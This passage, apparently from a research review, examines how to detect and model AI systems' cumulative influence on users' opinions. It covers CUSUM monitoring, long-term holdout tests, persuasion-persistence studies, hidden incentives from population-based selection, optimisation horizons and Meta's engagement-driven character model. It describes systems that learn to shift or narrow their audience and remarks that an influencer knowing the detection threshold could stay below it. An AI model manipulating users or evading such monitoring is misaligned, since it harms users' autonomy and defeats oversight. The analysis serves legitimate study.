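Noise hides the push mainly when she judges each week separately. With 96 users per group, the one-year test had 80% power. If she instead tests each week's change at the 5% level, she has about a 10% chance of an alarm in any given week. She can expect about 5 alarms in the year, compared with 2.6 if there were no push, a difference she would find hard to detect. If she raises the weekly threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 5%, her chance of detecting the push at least once falls to about 14%. Adding up the same 52 measurements and testing the total once gives her an 80% chance of detecting it.

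Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem for programs in chaotic environments, where any action can have large and unpredictable consequences. A strong penalty stops the program from acting at all, but one weak enough to let it act may also allow harm, because the measure cannot distinguish harm from chaotic change. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single paths, as Carroll and colleagues later did in their definition of influence.

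Delayed effects are harder to capture by adding up stepwise deviations. Suppose that in its first week the assistant persuades a user to subscribe to a newsletter, which then moves her opinion by 0.1 points a week. The newsletter has no effect in that first week, so the stepwise deviation is zero. In later weeks it arrives whether or not she uses the assistant, so those deviations are zero too. Their sum remains zero while the assistant's total effect grows to about 26 points in five years. A 12-week rollout from the first week would record about 1.2 points. Naiff and Goel point out that any fixed window misses impact that occurs after it closes.

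### Detecting a change by cumulative sums

A running total, meaning the sum of measured deviations since a fixed starting date, works best if the influence began near that date. If the assistant acquires its slant in an update three years later, the total already contains three years of noise. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, deals with an unknown starting date. Each week the analyst calculates

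Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Here xₜ is the week's change in average opinion among the assistant's users minus the change in the control group. The allowance k is usually half the weekly effect she wants to detect, which in this case is 0.05.

Without a push, xₜ averages zero, so subtracting k tends to lower the sum. The formula stops the sum from falling below zero, so a long period without a push does not hide a later one. With a push of 0.1 points a week, the sum rises by 0.05 a week on average and eventually passes h.

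With 800 people per group, xₜ has a standard error of 0.1. A standard approximation then gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Weeks between false alarms with no push | Weeks to detect a push of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 340 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 940 | 10 |

Raising the threshold by 0.1 adds about two weeks of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. The allowance also determines which pushes are too slow for the method to detect well. With h at 0.5, a push of 0.02 points a week would take about 200 weeks to cause an alarm, and would have added 4 points by then. The analyst can lower k to find slower pushes, but she then has to raise h to keep false alarms equally rare. An influencer who knew k could also stay below it.

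Even CUSUM would take more than five years on average to detect the same push in one user, if she tuned it to that push and allowed one false alarm every ten years. A company that monitored a million users separately in this way would get about 100,000 false alarms a year.

### How long platforms run their tests

Commercial experiments typically last between 3 days and 3 months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for 3 months or longer, and Facebook and Pinterest have each run one for more than a year. The participants agreed that companies care most about outcomes over quarters or years, but usually extrapolate to them from short tests.

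Longer tests are expensive and often badly planned. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how companies should stage their online experiments, reports that nobody learns anything from most long-term holdouts. It recommends them only where a company has a clear objective, such as checking whether a large early gain lasts, or strongly believes that users will respond differently over time. This is sensible advice for product decisions, but it would also rule out most holdouts that might have found an unexpected influence.

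Companies have some evidence that short tests are good enough for their purposes. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are more interesting. But decisions can match even when the measured effects differ in size, and two months is still short. Sigerson and colleagues also caution that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams tend to end tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run long are not a representative sample.

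### What longer tests found

The same paper collects cases from company reports and earlier research in which time made a difference.

| Change | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group | Activity was higher by most measures after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
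| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was above the holdout's after three months |
| Pandora changed how many adverts listeners heard | An effect at two months | The effect could be more than twice as large after a year |
| Pinterest added badging | Daily users rose by 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |

In the Pinterest case, the early test overstated the lasting effect, so an analyst can't multiply a short result by the number of weeks. All these outcomes concern activity on a platform. They show that people's habits can keep changing for months after a product changes, but they don't measure how quickly an assistant would change people's beliefs.

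Several of these tests also mix two effects. If people who see more adverts click on them less often, the adverts may be worse today, or months of bad adverts may have taught people to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two. Its researchers tracked browsers by their cookies and showed one fixed group a changed set of adverts for several months. They then showed that group and the control group the same adverts again. Any remaining difference came from what the groups had experienced earlier.

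To avoid waiting until the end, the researchers also drew a new group each day from people who normally saw the ordinary adverts, and showed it the changed adverts for that day only. Both this group and the fixed group saw the same version that day, but only the fixed group had been seeing it for months. The difference between them therefore measured the accumulated change while it was happening. The daily group alone would have missed that change, much as a stepwise baseline does.

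In studies of ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Most of the studies lasted about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues report that strong long-term effects on smartphones led Google to cut the number of adverts on its mobile pages by about half over two years. They measured only groups, and found it "basically impossible" to isolate such small effects by statistical modelling without the right experimental design.

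Facebook has kept a much longer holdout. Since 2013 it has randomly assigned some new accounts to a group that sees almost no adverts. This group made up about 0.5% of all users in 2022. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta, surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside the group in 13 countries. They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month and told them the offer might be carried out. People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who saw almost none. But the median price for giving it up was $31.04 with adverts and $31.95 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

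The study had 80% power only for differences of at least $3.18, about 10% of the median. Even with nine years of exposure and more than 50,000 participants, it could therefore have missed a smaller effect on how much people valued the service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora in which listeners were three times as sensitive to adverts as a one-month test would have shown.

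## How long influence lasts and whether it adds up

In the carbon-tax example, the assistant moves opinion by 26 points in five years because nothing reverses its weekly pushes. If users drift back towards their old views between pushes, the total shift eventually stops growing and may stay very small.

The simplest model of this needs two numbers. One is p, the size of each push. The other is r, the share of an existing shift that remains when the next push arrives. If Sₜ is the total shift just after push number t, then

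Sₜ = r·Sₜ₋₁ + p.

When r is 1, nothing fades and n pushes add up to np. When r is below 1, the total levels off at

p / (1 − r),

because a shift of that size loses exactly p before the next push, which then restores it. If half of a shift survives from one push to the next, the total never exceeds the size of two pushes. If nine-tenths survives, it can approach the size of ten.

The value of r depends on how often the pushes come. A shift that shrinks by 60% in a month shrinks by about 19% in a week, so r is 0.81 for weekly pushes. If the assistant adds 0.1 points a week, the total shift would then level off at about half a point. The same assistant could therefore move opinion by 26 points or by half a point, depending on r.

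### What remains of one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. When the researchers surveyed participants again a month after the first experiment, 36% of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

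*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a separate experiment about election candidates, gives a similar figure. Conversations raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points, and about a third of that increase remained a month later.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional canvassers, argued with UK participants about ten policy questions. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the 4,055 participants again. The effects below are in points, relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

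| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Chance could easily explain the remaining human effect. The remaining AI effect is harder to attribute to chance, but its confidence interval runs from about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, although they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the main experiments. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned for the follow-up at similar rates.

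The effects on donations also faded. In another of their experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the share they gave by 21 percentage points, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

The one-month and ten-month figures for political opinions don't fit a constant r. If a shift kept 40% of its size each month, only 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. One explanation is that fading slows down, so that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. Another is that the mismatch comes from the studies themselves, which used different sets of AI models and different control groups. Nobody has published monthly measurements of the same people that would show which explanation is right.

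Two shorter studies found no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then discussed four of the acts with each person, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, ratings of acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 right after it, and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, but the difference between 7.0 and 6.8 was not statistically significant.

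The sample is small. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the offender was inconsistent.

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a dialogue with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The average effect was the same size 14 days later, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow a loss of about half. The result is therefore compatible with the fading found in the political studies, since an effect that falls to 40% of its original size after a month would still be at about two-thirds after two weeks.

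### A year of monthly pushes

Suppose someone receives a 10-point push, roughly the immediate effect in the political studies, in the same direction once a month. If 40% of the accumulated effect remains after each month, the total levels off at 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7 points.

Now suppose instead that 14% of each push never fades. For 40% of the push to remain after one month, the other 86% has to supply the missing 26 percentage points, so it keeps 0.26 / 0.86, or about 30%, of its size each month. The share of a push that remains after k months is then

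0.14 + 0.86 × 0.30ᵏ.

The fading parts of all the pushes together level off at about 12 points, while the lasting parts grow by 1.4 points a month. The table gives the total just after the latest push.

| Number of monthly pushes | Steady fading | 14% never fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 45.9 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 96.3 |

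The two versions differ by less than a point after three months and by more than 12 points after a year. In the version with a lasting part, only 1.4 of the first 10 points are permanent, compared with 16.8 of the 29.1 points after a year. A short test would therefore mostly measure influence that soon disappears, and could easily miss the part that builds up.

This calculation combines a one-month figure from one study with a figure from another study that had a median follow-up of ten months. It also assumes that every push adds its full 10 points regardless of what came before. The lasting share is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 3% to 26%, which would put the total after a year between about 19 and 40 points. The assumption that this share never fades goes beyond the evidence, which stops at ten months. If the lasting part also faded, only more slowly, the total would eventually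 level off. The 96-point total after five years is better read as a sign that the assumptions break down than as a forecast.

Under the same assumptions, the carbon-tax assistant's weekly pushes would add up to about 4 points over five years, far below 26 but about eight times the result with steady fading.

### Experiments with repeated conversations

The direct test would have people take part in many conversations that argue for the same side of one question, and track their opinions throughout. No such experiment seems to have been published. Participants in the 2026 persuasion study averaged about four conversations each, but the conversations within any one experiment were on different issues. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects as a question for future work.

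*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design. It describes a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views and how firmly they still held their original arguments. The paper doesn't analyse whether opinions kept moving, and no later work seems to have done so.

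The dataset may not be able to show whether influence adds up. The models were instructed to point out fallacies and had no fixed position to argue for, and there was no comparison group without AI conversations. A person who reports a change of 20 points every week may have moved 80 points in one direction or gone back and forth. The 770 participants are those who finished every session and survey, out of 2,644 who registered, so they may be unusually interested in talking to an AI.

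Researchers have made more use of repeated conversations when studying how people feel about chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the AI's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend, for example by joking, claiming feelings and sharing confidences. The friendlier versions led people to see the AI more as a friend and less as a tool, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. This difference was present after a week and then stayed about the same. The accumulation model produces that pattern when most of a shift fades between conversations, but a lasting first impression would produce it too.

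In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on these people's intention to seek AI companionship. Among people who used the AI regularly for a month, the effect was 5.8 points. The friendlier versions also had no detectable effect on belief that AI is conscious after one conversation, but had a 4.9-point effect after a month of regular use.

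These results are consistent with accumulation, but the timing of the measurements could also explain them. The people with one conversation had a month for its effect to fade, while the regular users answered at the end of their month of use. If one conversation raised the intention by 5.8 points and most of that faded within weeks, the results could look the same without any accumulation. Kirk and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

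Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied AI that readily agrees with its users. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with an assigned AI every other day or used no AI. Compared with users of a neutral AI, users of the agreeable AI had a weaker preference, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, for taking their problems to friends and family over the AI. This difference appeared early and persisted without clearly growing further. Users of the agreeable AI also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people.

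One measure, how understood users felt by the AI, did keep growing, and it grew faster with the agreeable version. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the growth must have come from changes in the users or in what they told it. But Kirk and colleagues found that this feeling declined over their four-week study, and faster with the friendlier versions, so the effect of repeated use seems to vary by setting.

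In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful with each session. This happened in every experimental group, so personalisation does not explain it.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant average effect on social health when people spent 10 minutes a day for 21 days with the companion chatbot Replika instead of playing word games. The study's 183 participants were too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction.

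Evidence about AI writing assistants is thinner. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, participants trusted and relied on the assistant more as they had good experiences with it. They felt in control of their writing even when they accepted its suggestions. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes even after a warning about the bias. Neither result establishes whether the influence on a writer builds up as they see more suggestions.

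### Reasons the pushes may not add up

Later pushes may be weaker than earlier ones, because someone who has already moved towards agreement has less room to move further. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement, compared with 9.4 overall. Suppose a person starts 60 points short of full agreement and each monthly push closes a sixth of the remaining gap, so the first push is worth 10 points. If 14% of each push lasts, the total is 23 points after a year and 47 after five years, compared with 29 and 96 if every push were worth 10 points.

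New material may also run out. In the 2026 study, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. A second conversation on the same question might mostly repeat claims the person has already heard. The 14% average could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of the change, or that about one person in seven kept all of it and the rest kept none. In the second case, further conversations can't add to the effect on people who are already fully persuaded, so the total effect grows only if other people are persuaded.

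Other people and campaigns also influence users in the opposite direction, and in the simple model, equally strong opposing influences cancel on average. The follow-up surveys already reflect some of this, because participants spent months reading the news and talking to others before answering. The measured r therefore reflects both forgetting and counter-arguments, and it could be higher in a society where most people use assistants with the same slant. Influence passing between friends could raise r further.

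People may also get used to the influencer. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier AI was 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested AI sales talk in a single shopping session and notes that repeated sessions could make it more persuasive or make customers sceptical.

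The size of the effects is another reason for doubt. The 10-point effects came from conversations in which models were instructed to persuade paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that conversations that long would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. An assistant with a mild slant would presumably have a much smaller effect per conversation, and nobody has measured whether small effects fade at the same rate as large ones.

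Influence might still build up through people using the AI more, even if their opinions level off. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three styles of AI, and 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Kirk and colleagues found that people who felt sadder when their conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship in future. That finding is a correlation, but if using an assistant makes people use it more, the pushes become larger or more frequent, and a model with a fixed p will underestimate the total.

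An experiment could test whether influence fades steadily or partly lasts by randomly assigning people to have either one conversation or twelve monthly ones on the same question, then surveying everyone a month after their last conversation. In both versions of the model, a single 10-point push would leave 4 points. Twelve such pushes would leave 6.7 points if their effects faded steadily and about 20 if 14% of each push lasted.

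## Fixed behaviour selected for its effect on users

The carbon-tax assistant's weekly push of 0.1 points could arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the assistant starts with no slant. Every two weeks, the company tests a new version whose weekly push towards supporting the tax is, by accident, 0.01 points higher or lower than the current one's. The company keeps whichever version brings more people back. If supporters of the tax return slightly more often, the version with the larger push might win 60% of these tests. The push would then grow by an average of 0.001 points per test and reach 0.1 points a week after 100 tests, or about four years. If the company had chosen between the versions at random, the average push would have stayed at zero.

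Each version in this example applies the same unchanging rule to every user, so an analyst who uses that rule as her fixed-policy baseline will find no shaping. The company responds to users when it chooses between versions, and a test within one version leaves that choice out. A comparison with natural drift would still find the 0.1 points, but it wouldn't reveal that selection had produced them.

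### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem in small simulations. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, or by making its users easier to predict, either by changing what they like or by driving some of them away. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen.

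In their terminology, an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A recommender that learns only from the current click may never discover that driving away unpredictable users would help it later. The danger is that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the score stays the same.

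Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out when this happens, environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step. If that randomness has a variance of 1 and the score is squared error, this raises the expected error by at least 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. A learner that minimises only its present error should ignore this opportunity.

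The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but constant cooperation earns more over time, at 0 points per step compared with −0.5 for constant defection. The learner's task is to maximise only its current reward, so it passes if it defects. It fails if it cooperates, even though cooperation is normally welcome, because cooperating shows that it is giving up current reward to improve its own future situation, which its training was supposed to prevent.

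### How an outer loop reveals them

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and repeats three operations at fixed intervals:

1. It scores each learner on its latest step.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
3. It randomly adjusts training settings, such as how quickly each learner updates.

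The individual learners still optimised only their immediate reward, and the reward was unchanged. But in large populations the learners often failed the tests, especially when the outer loop ran at short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to act in ways that raise its future reward, and the outer loop then copies that learner.

One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the learners do. When the researchers replaced the outer loop with one that added up rewards over the whole interval, the learners began to cooperate, but only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so the longer period could not be the only explanation.

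The explanation is that past and present behaviour are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector tends to score −0.5. In a population of cooperators, one that switches to defection earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection lowers its score to −0.5, and it ranks last. A standard learning method with no outer loop could make the same mistake. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only under starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to produce this result.

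A company can't limit its selection to the versions' immediate effects on users just by scoring them on the last day of a product test, because by then each version's users have been using it for the whole test.

### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, and more loyal types are more likely to be drawn. The recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks according to her interests. Users of her type then become more loyal if they like the top article and less loyal if they don't, and their interest in that type of article grows slightly.

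The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict clicks. In one condition, an outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate ones. In the other, 20 recommenders with the same random seeds learned without copying. The two conditions differ only in whether there is selection between versions, so the second serves as a control of the kind that tests of a single version lack.

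Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, and it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type. The researchers had built some shift into the environment, so it happened in both conditions, and only the extra shift under selection is evidence of a revealed incentive. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, this extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, selection was associated with less shift, perhaps because only fairly good predictors can benefit from a changed audience.

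Per-user tests can miss a narrowing audience, because an audience can narrow without anyone changing their mind. If the assistant's answers annoy opponents of the carbon tax and they leave, average support for the tax rises among its users. A test that follows only the people who stay would correctly find that their opinions hadn't changed, but would miss the opponents' departure.

The results held only when the initial audience was fairly evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality. The experiments show that selection between learners can reward influence that each learner's own training does not account for. They do not show how strong this effect is in current AI products.

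### Rotating the learners

The proposed remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy it has already used before the outer loop scores the learners. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the score of the next learner to use that copy, and cooperating no longer gives it an advantage over its rivals.

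Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift, and it made learning harder when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to that environment because the audiences grow apart, so a recommendation that works for one may fail for the next.

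A company could try something similar by moving users to a different version each day, so that no version benefits much from its own earlier effects on them. But the method assumes that the versions don't influence one another, which fails if users of different versions talk. It would also still reward influence that benefits a version within the same day. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would only remove the reward for influence, so a version could still change its users by accident.

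### Longer and shorter horizons

The number of future steps that count towards a system's reward is its optimisation horizon. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so a system that exposes him at every step for H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Carroll and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that influencing Bob is optimal for every horizon longer than two steps. Bob and the system's abilities stay the same as the horizon grows, but the later gains from influencing him have more time to outweigh the initial loss.

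They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states, in an environment with no randomness and no way back from the second state. Suppose influencing her would raise the system's long-run average reward by a fixed margin over the best policy that leaves her alone. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy influences her. The system loses reward once, when it changes her, but gains the margin at every later step. If the change loses it 50 points of reward and the margin is half a point per step, the gains exceed the loss after 100 steps.

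Real opinions can change back, so the proof does not directly cover them. But a system can have an incentive to influence users even when the change isn't permanent. Bob returns to his original views as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, yet influencing him is still worthwhile because each new exposure both keeps him converted and earns 100.

Shortening the horizon can remove influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but not influence that is rewarded immediately, and it can hide the later harm from such influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but damages the user's trust later. A system with a one-step horizon selects clickbait, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. They report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a system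 learn how to make its users addicted.

An incentive to influence the user can also appear at some horizons and disappear at longer ones. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward falling by 1 each step, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An auditor who checked horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive at either.

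### Short-sighted systems with long-term scores

It can also be difficult to tell what a system's horizon is. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Such a system considers only one choice at a time, but the company can repeatedly retrain it in the following way:

1. Deploy a version that picks the item with the best predicted long-term result.
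2. Record what users do over the longer period.
3. Retrain the predictor on those records, and deploy a new version that uses it.

Retraining measures the long-term value of each choice under the latest version, and the next version picks the choices with the highest value. Carroll and colleagues point out that these are the two alternating steps of a standard reinforcement-learning method. If the predictions of long-term value are accurate enough, the process converges on the best policy for the long-term metric. The effective horizon is then the longest period the metric covers, even though every version is a fixed rule that picks one item at a time.

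The argument is limited because good long-term predictions are hard to make, users and content change between rounds, and companies filter and reorder recommendations. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had studied how far this reduces a system's ability to influence people.

### Product tests that reward easier users

Companies usually choose between versions with A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to one version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that a version can win such a test because of how it changes users' requests. In the paper's example, 100 users of each version ask for a routine email, and the platform counts a draft as a success if the user copies it. Users who get an unusable draft leave. A merely usable draft leads users to ask for another routine one, while an excellent draft encourages them to try something difficult.

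| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine requests in the second round | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 | 80 |
| Success in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good at both tasks, but it loses the test because its excellent drafts have made users more ambitious. A company that followed the result would keep the model that had led people to expect less. If it repeatedly made such choices, it could select for low expectations without anyone intending to.

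Li separates a model's performance on a shared set of requests from its performance on the requests it leads users to make. On the old model's second-round requests, the new model would have succeeded 87.8% of the time, 4.4 percentage points more than the old one. But the change in what users ask for lowers its success rate by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind. A company can therefore look for this kind of selection by replaying the same requests to both versions. If one version does better with live users but not on the shared requests, the reason may be a change in its users' behaviour. However, earlier versions may already have shaped the requests used in the replay.

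### A documented case at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the language model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. The main training reward came from a model that predicted which replies trained annotators would find more engaging. Meta also drew on users' behaviour to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to help select example replies for the next version.

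Their reinforcement learning optimised a single reply to a fixed conversation, so this inner loop did not account for longer-term effects. The developers compared versions over a longer period, in seven-day A/B tests that typically gave the new and current versions 10% of traffic each. They measured breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much active users used them). Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both measures. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

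The live tests also affected how the developers trained later versions. They switched to a different reinforcement-learning method after it raised breadth by 1.5% in a direct comparison. Version 12 scored unusually well with the reward model for user conversations but reduced depth by 2.9% and hardly changed breadth, so they set a limit on how far later versions should outscore their predecessors. That limit protects against a misleading training score but does not restrict how much a version can change its users.

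Users were also part of the loop because their conversations became training data. Training on conversations with the latest version gave 10.6% more depth than training on conversations with earlier versions, so each version learned best from exchanges that its immediate predecessor had helped to create. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of training on examples close to the model's current behaviour, an explanation that doesn't require users to have changed.

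This is a clear case of a company using user feedback and week-long tests to change a deployed model. The developers measured only engagement, so the tests are not evidence that the model changed anyone's views or preferences. People may have talked to version 14 more because its replies were better, because they had become attached to it, or both. Switching both groups to the same version after the seven days, as Google did with adverts, could help to distinguish these explanations. If version 14's users remained more engaged, their earlier experience would have changed them.

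### Effect, incentive and goal

"The system manipulates its users" can mean that the system has an effect on them, that training rewarded that effect, or that the system represents the effect as a goal. Each claim needs different evidence, and the earlier claims can be true without the later ones.

Measuring an effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. A randomised holdout can provide this comparison, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the developer trained the system.

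The claim that training rewarded the effect is a claim about why this version exists rather than another. The strongest evidence would come from repeating the selection without letting the effect influence the score, for example by scoring each version only on people who had never used it. If the resulting versions have less effect on users, the original selection rewarded the effect. An easier check is to compare the selected versions with versions that developed without selection, as the news simulation did. This would show whether selection increased the effect, but not whether the effect helped versions get selected.

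That last distinction matters because a high score and an effect on users can go together by accident. Suppose a company rewards short answers, and short answers make people more certain of their views by leaving out caveats. Selection would then increase certainty even though the company never rewarded it. Carroll and colleagues count such a case as an incentive for influence if every optimal policy has the side effect, since accidental influence can also do harm. Other researchers use "incentive" more narrowly, for cases where control over the person would itself help the system score higher.

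Saying that a system has a goal is a further claim about what happens inside it. In the prisoner's-dilemma test by Krueger and colleagues, the entire policy was one number that set the probability of defecting. That policy could not contain a plan or a representation of the future, but selection still produced learners that gave up present reward for later gains. Behaviour that looks like investment in a user's future is therefore weak evidence of a goal.

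Better evidence would come from testing whether the system changes tactics when a familiar one stops working. If, without further training, it found another that influenced users in the same direction, that would suggest it was pursuing the change itself. Researchers could also look inside the model for a representation of what the user will come to believe, then alter it and see whether the model chooses a different answer. Meta's account includes neither test, and a model that had only learned which replies score well could have produced all the engagement gains Meta reports.

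## Influence that spreads from person to person

Suppose the carbon-tax assistant changes its users' opinions, and the users then change the opinions of people they know. A small model shows how much of this a per-user test can miss. In the model, a person's opinion shifts by 1 point if she is treated, meaning that she uses the assistant, plus 0.8 times the average shift in the whole population. If a share p of the population uses the assistant, the average shift s satisfies

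s = p + 0.8s, so s = 5p.

Suppose the company randomly gives the assistant to half the population. The average shift is then 2.5 points, and social influence adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points to everyone. Treated people move 3 points and untreated people move 2, so the test measures an effect of 1 point. If the company then gives the assistant to everyone, the average shift is 5 points.

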